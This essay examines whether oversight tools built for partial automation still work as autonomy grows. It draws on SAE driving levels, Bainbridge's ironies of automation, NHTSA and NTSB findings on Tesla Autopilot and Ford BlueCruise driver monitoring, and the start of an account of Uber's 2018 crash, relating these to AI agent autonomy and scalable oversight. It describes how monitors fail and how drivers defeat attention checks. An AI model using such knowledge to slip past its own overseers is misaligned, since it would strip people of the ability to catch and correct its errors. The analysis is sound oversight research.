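# Whether safety tools built for weak AI still work at higher levels of autonomy

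## The claim, and how driving automation is divided into levels

An oversight tool is any device or procedure that lets people notice, prevent or correct an automated system's errors. Examples include a camera that checks whether a driver is looking at the road, a prompt that appears before a coding program deletes a file, and having people read a language model's answers and mark the bad ones. Many of these tools date from a time when the system did a small part of the job and a person did the rest. Engineers have since handed over much more of the job, first in cars and then in software. A tool *carries over* if it still catches or prevents errors after the system gains autonomy, meaning that people let it do more without them.

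### Three forms of the claim

People who argue about whether safety tools will still work for more autonomous AI often have different claims in mind. One is that today's tools will work unchanged. A weaker claim is that they will work with adjustments, and the pessimistic one is that they will have to be replaced.

Hardly anyone defends the unchanged form outright. In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, a noted sceptic of AI risk, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the world would get warning signs, including fully self-driving cars, before human-level AI arrived. Englander (2020) posted notes on the article, titled *New article from Oren Etzioni*, to the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. He remarked in passing that anyone who puts fully self-driving cars into practical use will already have had to solve more limited versions of AI safety. He has a point, because a car on public roads has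 to respond sensibly to objects that nobody listed in advance, as does any AI that acts in the world. But the unchanged form follows only if the limited solutions then scale up, and Englander called that a separate debate.

The claim may be more firmly embedded in law. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) write that the European Union's AI Act contains the assertion that human oversight is an effective way to regulate AI. They object that nobody supports this with evidence or defines what such oversight requires. On their reading, the Act relies on the unchanged form of the claim without stating it.

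OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has held each of the other two forms of the claim. The adjusted form appears in its *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early March 2025. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks) to arrive in a sudden jump, but now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. It reasoned that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore releases models step by step and studies what happens, which it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI cautioned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive", and said it wants methods that "improve rather than break" as models become more intelligent. Its example is AI-written critiques, which helped people notice flaws in a model's output. It also borrows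 from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles the practice of using several layers of defence, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail together.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the post. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of rewriting its own safety history and argued that the post leans towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The dispute is partly about the company's past, but it also bears on whether developers can rely on learning from the current system. They can do so only if its failures are visible and survivable, and if the next system is similar enough for the lesson to apply.

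OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, makes the replacement form of the claim. It discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Leike and Sutskever argue that this method relies on human supervision and that people will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". They propose building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight.

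The two OpenAI statements conflict less than they seem to. In the 2025 post, OpenAI also calls for methods that get stronger as the model does, and counts scalable oversight among them. More importantly, the 2023 argument is about capability, not autonomy. An overseer can fail because the work is too hard to judge or because they have stopped paying attention. Driving mainly provides evidence about the second kind of failure, since almost any licensed driver can tell when a car is drifting out of its lane. This is one of several reasons to be careful when comparing cars with AI. All three forms of the claim could well be true, each for a different tool.

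### The six driving levels

SAE International, an association of engineers, sets out the standard vocabulary in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels, from 0 to 5. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives a plain-language version in *Levels of Automation*. The most important questions for oversight are who watches the road and who is the fallback, meaning whoever must make the situation safe when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

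| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most warns, or steps in for a moment | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Human | Human |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Human | Human |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | System | Human, when asked |
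| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does all the driving everywhere | System | System |

The system takes over monitoring the road at Level 3, but a human remains the fallback until Level 4. At Level 3, the human must therefore take over when something goes wrong, even though they were allowed to stop watching the road.

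The international version of the standard, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), illustrates the difference with two sequences of events. At Level 3, if something breaks or the car leaves its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was built for), the "fallback-ready user" takes over. If that person fails to do so, the car may do something crude, such as stopping in its lane. At Level 4, the system reaches a "minimal risk condition" by itself, even after a complete loss of power. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper on grading the autonomy of software, says that Levels 3 and 4 differ in who is responsible for the fallback, not in driving skill. A Level 3 car could in principle drive better than a Level 4 car.

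A Level 4 car may still need a human for some purposes. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes trips on which a person must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips on which they must drive if prompted in order to reach the destination. The person is a fallback only in the first case. Someone who has to drive the last few miles because the car's service area ends there, but who could let the car park instead, is not an oversight tool.

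SAE International defines levels by the role the design expects of each party, regardless of what that party actually does. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, still has the role of driver. Likewise, a car can count as Level 2 with nobody watching the road. Richard Hawkins writes in the University of York's *Driver assist* that the safety case for many driver assistance systems depends on a driver who is aware of what is happening and able to resume control, and that neither assumption is necessarily true of ordinary drivers. The level also applies only to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car may be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 on the next street.

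Automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance have no level of their own because they intervene only briefly and don't change the driver's role. From Level 3 upwards, SAE International counts crash avoidance as part of the automated driving system's own job. Emergency braking is a separate check on a human driver, but when the system drives, avoiding a crash is one of the tasks it may get wrong, and there is an independent check only if the engineers keep one.

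### Levels for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code. The term has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI emphasises systems that do tasks for a user independently, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, emphasises language models that direct their own processes and choice of tools.

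Several groups have proposed autonomy levels for agents, and a reader who comes from cars will be tempted to line up the numbers. They do not line up. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

- At Level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- At Level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. Both sides plan and do parts of the task, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
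- At Level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and acts, and the user gives feedback but may have no way to take control directly.
- At Level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent involves only when it cannot continue, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- At Level 5 the user is an *observer*, with activity logs to read and an emergency off-switch.

An agent at Level 4 still depends on approval from a person, who can easily give it without thinking, whereas a car at Level 4 has no human fallback. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) describes other scales, some based on how long a system's tasks would take a human, from minutes to months, and others on whether a human is in, on or off the loop. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE scale to agents. They note that the field has no standard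 way to classify autonomy, and they rate an agent's efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately.

The driving levels rely on an operational design domain and a duty to reach a safe state, and agents mostly lack both. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads and weather, in which it is designed to drive itself. A similar set of conditions is hard to define for agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models, found them doing work as varied as email triage and cyber espionage. A Level 4 car that cannot go on must bring itself to safety, whereas the Level 5 agent that Feng and colleagues describe keeps trying solutions when it meets an obstacle, or finds a way around it. Their description measures how little the agent needs its user, but doesn't cover what happens when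 the agent is wrong.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* takes the opposite view and calls the parallel structural. People set the purpose and the bounds, and the machine has full authority inside the bounds and none outside, much as a robotaxi drives itself within its service area while the passenger picks the destination. This seems a sensible way to build agents, but it accurately describes them only where somebody has drawn the bounds and enforces them.

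Feng and colleagues make a stronger case for their main point, that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can set the same model, with the same tools, to consult the user before every action or never. For oversight, this means that a system can become more autonomous overnight through a change of settings, without a new model.

### What an intervention needs

To stop an error, an overseer in a car or at a screen has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, and have the time and means to act before the harm is done.

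Manheim and Homewood arrive at much the same conditions for what they call active oversight, in which a person monitors a system in real time. They consider the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement and say that people too often take understanding for granted. Their example of missing understanding is a language model that changes code in a complex system. Automated tests may catch a fault, but a person watching the changes, even a developer who works on the system every day, often cannot tell what they will do. Their example of missing time is fuel injection in a car engine, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it with limits they set in advance.

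Means are the easiest of the four to overlook. Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements where a person only approves decisions a computer has already made, in a process that wasn't designed to handle a refusal. An off-switch is a real means of action and helps when stopping is safe, but it does little when an agent is halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another.

The needs also depend on each other. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 95 feet every second, so a driver who notices a problem late has also lost the time to understand it. An overseer who can halt a system without losing anything needs much less understanding, because they can halt it whenever they are in doubt.

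### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how automation wears away all four needs long before anyone had a self-driving car or a language model to supervise. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. An irony, in her definition, is a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. (The definition that *The ironies of human factors* (2025) credits to her, a solution that makes the problem worse, is a stronger one.)

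She starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and wants to eliminate them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The main ones are watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and both become harder because the automation does everything else.

Bainbridge cites the psychologist Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. An alarm can monitor instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and an operator will not check equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they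 are. The automation may even hide a fault by compensating for a slow drift until the drift is beyond control, so she advises that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Operators need time to understand what a plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has not had that time and must act on minimal information. Deeper knowledge of the plant fades too, since people easily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

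She argues that if a plant can fail within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The operator's means to act include manual skill, which decays without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Months of monitoring can make an experienced operator perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also usually take over when something unusual is wrong, so they need more skill than average at a time when they have less.

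Bainbridge also makes an argument that applies more to AI than to cars. If a decision can be fully specified, a computer can make it faster than a person can and take more factors into account. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear whose decision should be accepted when the two disagree. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer under these conditions an "impossible task". Forty years later, OpenAI stated a similar worry about models smarter than their supervisors.

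The paper is a short review without experiments of its own, and it concerns trained staff whose job is to watch. Matters are probably worse for drivers, who have less training. The paper is also less fatalistic than its reputation. Bainbridge suggests automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap, a period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and computers that decide by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this makes them less efficient. But she denies that better automation makes the operator cheaper to maintain, because the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

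### Why the middle can be the worst place

A system with weaker oversight isn't necessarily more dangerous overall, because it may also fail less often. To see how the two effects trade off, suppose that a person watches each of three cars whose automation fails at different rates. The number of uncaught failures per mile is the failure rate per mile multiplied by the share of failures the person misses.

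| The automation fails once per | The person misses | One uncaught failure per |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 5% of failures | 2,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 80% of failures | 1,250 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 80% of failures | 12,500 miles |

The driver of the 100-mile car is constantly reminded to pay attention and catches nearly every failure. The 1,000-mile car goes ten times as far between failures, but its driver has relaxed and misses sixteen times the share of them, so more failures per mile go uncaught. With a driver this inattentive, the automation would have to go 1,600 miles between failures just to match the 100-mile car. The 10,000-mile car goes much farther than that, so it is safer than the 100-mile car even with an equally inattentive driver.

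Human monitoring has carried over badly to the 10,000-mile car, where the share of failures caught has dropped from 95% to 20%. Yet that car is the safest of the three. Even with nobody watching, it would have only one uncaught failure per 10,000 miles, five times better than the 100-mile car with its alert driver. Whether a tool carries over is therefore a separate question from whether the whole system is safe. Hawkins mentions that some developers, including Waymo, regard full autonomy as safer than partial autonomy that relies on the driver, and this kind of arithmetic is one way to make sense of that view.

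The example assumes all failures are equally bad. If the rare failures of the 10,000-mile car each did ten times the harm, it would be no better than the 1,000-mile car. The example also assumes the miss rates are known. To estimate a miss rate, a developer has to watch people respond to failures, and a hundred failures take 10,000 miles of driving in the 100-mile car but a million miles in the 10,000-mile car.

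## Tesla Autopilot: checking that the driver is watching

A Level 2 car depends on its driver to catch whatever the automation misses, so most makers add driver monitoring, a set of sensors and warnings that check whether the driver is paying attention. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented case, because NHTSA spent years studying crashes in which drivers passed this check but did not see what was in front of them.

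Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classifies Autopilot as Level 2.

### What the sensors measure

Autopilot's original check relies on a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel. This force is supposed to show that the driver has a hand on the wheel and is therefore watching the road. Both inferences can be wrong, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without turning it, or turn it without looking up.

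For *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed each of them for a month. Where the video showed the driver's hands, 52% of the mildest reminders began while at least one hand was already on the wheel. Drivers stopped 14% of all reminders by turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which Autopilot accepts as a sign of engagement, and 3% by nudging the steering wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

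The reminders come in stages. First the car displays a small icon, a flashing blue light and a text prompt to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver doesn't respond for about 15 seconds, the light flashes faster and the car sounds a tone, then two tones. In the last stage the tone is continuous, the car slows down, and the driver loses Autosteer for the rest of the trip. The car sometimes skips stages.

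These cars already had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring until later. A camera comes closer to measuring attention because it can record where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. It cannot record what the driver is thinking about, and Mueller and colleagues point out that no system on the market can.

### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA's inquiry began with Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles. In June 2022 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, and investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), they used the cars' video, data recorders and logs for 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022. For the other 510, from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs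 for some.

NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excluded 489 of the 956 crashes because they had too little data, were another driver's fault, did not involve Autopilot or were unrelated to the inquiry. In 145 of the remaining 467, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

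For 109 frontal crashes in the first batch, investigators could measure how long an engaged driver would have seen the hazard before impact. The distances in the last column are for a car traveling at 70 miles per hour, or about 103 feet per second.

| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 1,027 feet or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 513 to 1,027 feet |
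| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 205 to 513 feet |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | Under 205 feet |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. At 70 miles per hour, a driver who reacts in a second and a half and then brakes as hard as a good car can on a dry road stops in roughly 320 feet, nearly 200 feet less than the car would travel in five seconds without braking.

In 135 incidents where the data showed what the driver did, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

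The most important finding for oversight is that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's pre-recall criteria for attention. They had not defeated or ignored the monitoring. The signal the car required from them did not show whether they were watching.

NHTSA's 956 cases cannot show what share of inattentive drivers the tool caught, because investigators never see the crashes that a reminder prevented. The tool may have caught many. The cases do establish that a driver could satisfy the torque test and still miss a hazard in plain view for ten seconds.

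Another weakness is that the attention check and the off-switch share one control, the steering wheel. Drivers respond to a reminder by turning the wheel slightly, but a firm enough turn cancels Autosteer. Cruise control stays on, so a driver who switches Autosteer off by accident may believe the car is still steering. In the first batch, 43 of the 55 crashes involving an accidental switch-off came less than five seconds after it.

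NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier. The other systems it tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring automatically, while Autopilot resisted the driver and then shut Autosteer off, which can discourage people from taking part in the driving. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Its main complaint was that Tesla combined a weak check on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely. On that view, the same torque sensor might have been good enough for a more limited system.

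### The recall, and whether it worked

In December 2023, before NHTSA closed the case, Tesla recalled every car it had built with any version of Autopilot, about two million. In its filing for recall 23V-838, Tesla accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update meant to make the warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which features were on. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, as remedied by the end of 2025.

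Recalls that need a garage visit seldom reach that figure, but it measures only how many cars received the update. NHTSA doubted that the update worked. On 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22-002, it opened a query into the remedy, described in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The agency already knew of 20 crashes after the update. Tesla had also told NHTSA that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it.

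Twenty crashes are weak evidence on their own, because no update would prevent every crash and nobody knew how many miles the updated cars had driven. NHTSA's tests are stronger evidence. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that the agency covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Anything the update added therefore seems to depend on the camera having a clear view, and a driver who covers the lens would face only the old torque test.

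The query appears to be still open more than two and a half years later, with no public finding on whether the remedy worked.

People have kept filming Tesla drivers who seem to be asleep. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026) cites an NBC News investigation that found 43 such videos, 17 of them posted in 2026. Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to the Transportation Secretary in September 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards with the camera blocked, or with drivers who wear sunglasses or hats to interfere with it, according to *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla says both Autopilot and its more capable system require a fully attentive driver.

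Videos that people choose to post are a poor guide to how common sleeping at the wheel is, and some could be staged. But a sleeping driver should be the easiest case for an attention check to catch. If even a few of the 2026 videos are genuine, the check still fails to stop some drivers whose eyes are shut, at least for the length of the clips.

### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can also change lanes and obey traffic signals. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, and the driver has the same duty to watch as with Autopilot. The tool for checking that the driver is watching stays much the same, so the system is a direct test of whether that tool still works when the car does more of the driving. NHTSA has two open investigations into the system.

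The agency opened an investigation in October 2025 over cars that broke traffic laws. PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* reported that the agency had 58 incident reports and that the investigation covered 2,882,566 vehicles, nearly every Tesla with the system. Many of the drivers said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. A driver has a second or two to intervene when a car runs a red light, so a reminder that comes after several seconds of inattention is too late.

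The other investigation concerns poor visibility. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also wrote software to warn the driver when something such as sun glare degraded the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect the poor conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, the car had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million cars.

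With this tool, the car checks itself and alerts the driver, whereas driver monitoring checks the driver. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but these failures were not obvious. An attentive driver might still have noticed the glare or the fog, but a driver who had learned to wait for warnings would not have received one in time.

Knowing that the system was on during a crash is not enough to tell whether the automation failed, the driver failed, or both did. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Texas in 2026, federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor, which suggests that the software was not to blame (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson found further deaths in federal filings, but the published records are redacted (*Tesla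 Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

### Ford BlueCruise: a camera that watches the eyes

Fatal crashes have occurred even with a camera tracking the driver's gaze, which suggests that the trouble with Autopilot is not simply that torque is a bad measure of attention. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera on the steering column follows their eyes and head. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this mode drove into stationary vehicles, killing three people in total.

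The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, published its findings two years later. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), explains that the car gave a warning if the driver looked away from the road for five seconds without a break. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer.

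In San Antonio, the driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, the camera recorded him looking at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He looked ahead for one second in total, never long enough to make out the stopped Honda. Throughout, the system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

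The monitoring had some effect. It warned the driver 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash, and each time he looked up and then went back to the screen. The NTSB worked out that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver facing the windshield throughout the last five seconds. An image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a test driver in the same position and had him look at a phone. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windshield, because the phone was in the same direction as the road. Gaze direction is better evidence of attention than steering-wheel torque, but it is still a proxy, and here it was misleading.

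Other factors make it hard to judge the monitoring from either crash. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and was driving about 72 miles per hour in a 45 mph zone, and the driver of the stopped Honda in San Antonio had also been drinking. According to Collision Repair Mag, Ford said that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This is consistent with the NTSB's account, in which the monitoring worked as Ford had designed it.

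The design also relied heavily on the driver. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford feared that signs and bridges would set off sudden braking. Both cars were going faster than that, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention the limit. Automatic emergency braking was also on, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of the system to react in such conditions. The driver was therefore the only protection against hitting a stopped car in these two crashes, and many drivers would not have known that.

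Europe has stricter rules. Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, requires a warning after three seconds of looking away, and another when short glances add up to ten seconds within any thirty-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the clock. The San Antonio driver's 14 to 20 seconds would have exceeded that limit. Euro NCAP also expects the system to detect a phone held at the top of the wheel. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, but the United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require one that covers repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight.

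A better rule would probably have prompted the San Antonio driver more often. It is less certain that he would have responded by driving, given what he did after the first two warnings. Board members were not optimistic about software fixes in general. According to CBT News, they concluded that the crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise. The NTSB still considered Ford's monitoring of both gaze and steering torque better than monitoring torque alone.

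### Whether these cars crash less

None of this shows that Level 2 cars are more dangerous than ordinary ones. A car with weak monitoring can still be safe if its automation is good enough, as with the 10,000-mile car described earlier, and Tesla argues that its cars are much safer. In a 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office challenged one of Tesla's safety claims, "85% less crashes", which came from a revised method of counting.

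NHTSA had objected to Tesla's figures two years earlier. Tesla learns of most crashes through wireless data from the car, and NHTSA found that the company largely receives these data only when an airbag or a similar device fires. Airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported US crashes. The data also go missing if the car has no signal or the crash breaks the antenna, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had not reported to the company. The absolute rates therefore leave out most crashes, though the comparison could still be right, since Tesla has typically counted airbag crashes on both sides of it. NHTSA's objection concerned the older figures, so the revised method needs its own check. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and if they choose easier roads, the crash rate will look better for that reason alone.

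Reporting can also make Tesla look worse than it is. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 of the crash reports that NHTSA requires for Level 2 systems, about 85% of the total by the NTSB's count. Most of its reports came from the wireless data. Ford, by contrast, learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a driver's post on an internet forum. The NTSB infers that other makers are missing many of their crashes. NHTSA does not think this explains the whole difference, and says it examined the circumstances of the crashes as well as the report counts.

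The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, avoids some of these problems by comparing cars of the same or similar models with and without the feature. In the study that the NTSB summarises, IIHS compared 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash avoidance features, such as emergency braking. It found that Level 2 did not reduce crashes any further, and concluded that partial automation is a convenience, not a safety feature. The study did not find that Level 2 increased crashes. The cars are now old, and the comparison cannot isolate the miles driven with Level 2 switched on.

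Even if Tesla's numbers were exactly right, they would measure the car and driver together, so nobody could tell from them how often the driver caught the car's mistakes or how often the reminders made the driver look up.

### How drivers adapt to the reminders

Mueller and colleagues come closer to answering that, because they watched what drivers did before and after each reminder. Their 14 volunteers drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 reminders, 98% of which never went beyond the first, silent stage. Over the month the pattern changed:

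| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Hands on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

Over time, drivers answered warnings faster and let far fewer of them escalate, which is the best evidence here that monitoring can change behaviour for the good. But the same drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and they took their hands off the wheel more. They had learned how long they could leave the car alone before the warnings became unpleasant, and they used the first reminder as their cue to respond. Someone who looked only at escalated reminders and lockouts would therefore conclude that the tool was working better each week.

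The researchers conclude, fairly hopefully, that if people learn a system's limits this quickly, a system with better limits could teach them better habits. That seems right but incomplete. The drivers learned to do whatever ended the reminder, which with a torque sensor meant nudging the wheel. A monitor that accepted only a proper look at the road would presumably teach people to look at the road, although the San Antonio driver's glances suggest they may learn to look only as long as the rule requires.

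The sample is small. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and the video was too poor to code the driver's gaze in about a third of the first-stage reminders. But studies of another carmaker's system had similar results. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* covers a later Volvo study of three groups with different versions of the software. One group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month, and all three were more distracted when using the system.

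Better automation may make drivers less attentive. The NTSB cites research in which drivers did other things considerably more with a later system than with an earlier one from the same maker, because the later one could steer for longer without a break. It also cites work on systems that share the steering with the driver. These hold the lane less precisely, which drivers can feel, so they stay more involved. Bainbridge had proposed a similar trade-off for process plants, with computers slow enough for the operator to follow.

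A carmaker that wants drivers to stay attentive may therefore have to sell a car that steers less well than it could. The alternative is to stop depending on the driver. Google chose to do this after a trial with commuters, and Tesla is now attempting it with its Cybercab taxis, which began commercial service in Austin in September 2026. The taxis have no conventional steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

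## Uber's 2018 fatal crash: emergency braking switched off and one operator watching

In March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with its factory automatic emergency braking switched off. That system tracks whatever is ahead with sensors and brakes if a collision looks imminent and the driver does nothing. Because it works whether or not the driver is paying attention, it ought to be one of the easiest oversight tools to keep when software takes over the driving.

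### What emergency braking does in ordinary cars

The largest study of automatic emergency braking combines carmakers' records of each car's equipment with police crash reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). Cars with the system rear-ended other vehicles 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023, so the technology seems to be improving.

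Emergency braking does much less for people outside cars. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* reports 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists for cars whose braking system is designed to detect pedestrians.

WardsAuto notes that the researchers have not yet determined whether the brakes activated in particular crashes, and careful buyers may account for some of the gap. But a halving of rear-end crashes is a large effect, whereas the IIHS found that Level 2 steering and speed control added no further benefit.

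A later US rule, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, though in March 2026 the Department of Transportation told a court that it was preparing to amend parts of the rule. No such requirement existed in 2018, so Uber broke no federal safety standard by switching the system off.

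### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group fitted a fleet of 2017 Volvo XC90s with its own sensors and driving software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the system as intended for Level 4 automation on routes Uber had mapped in advance. But during testing, a paid operator sat in the driver's seat and had to watch the road constantly, as a Level 2 driver must.

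Rafaela Vasquez was the operator on the evening of 18 March. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classed Herzberg as | Where it expected her to go | What the car and operator did |
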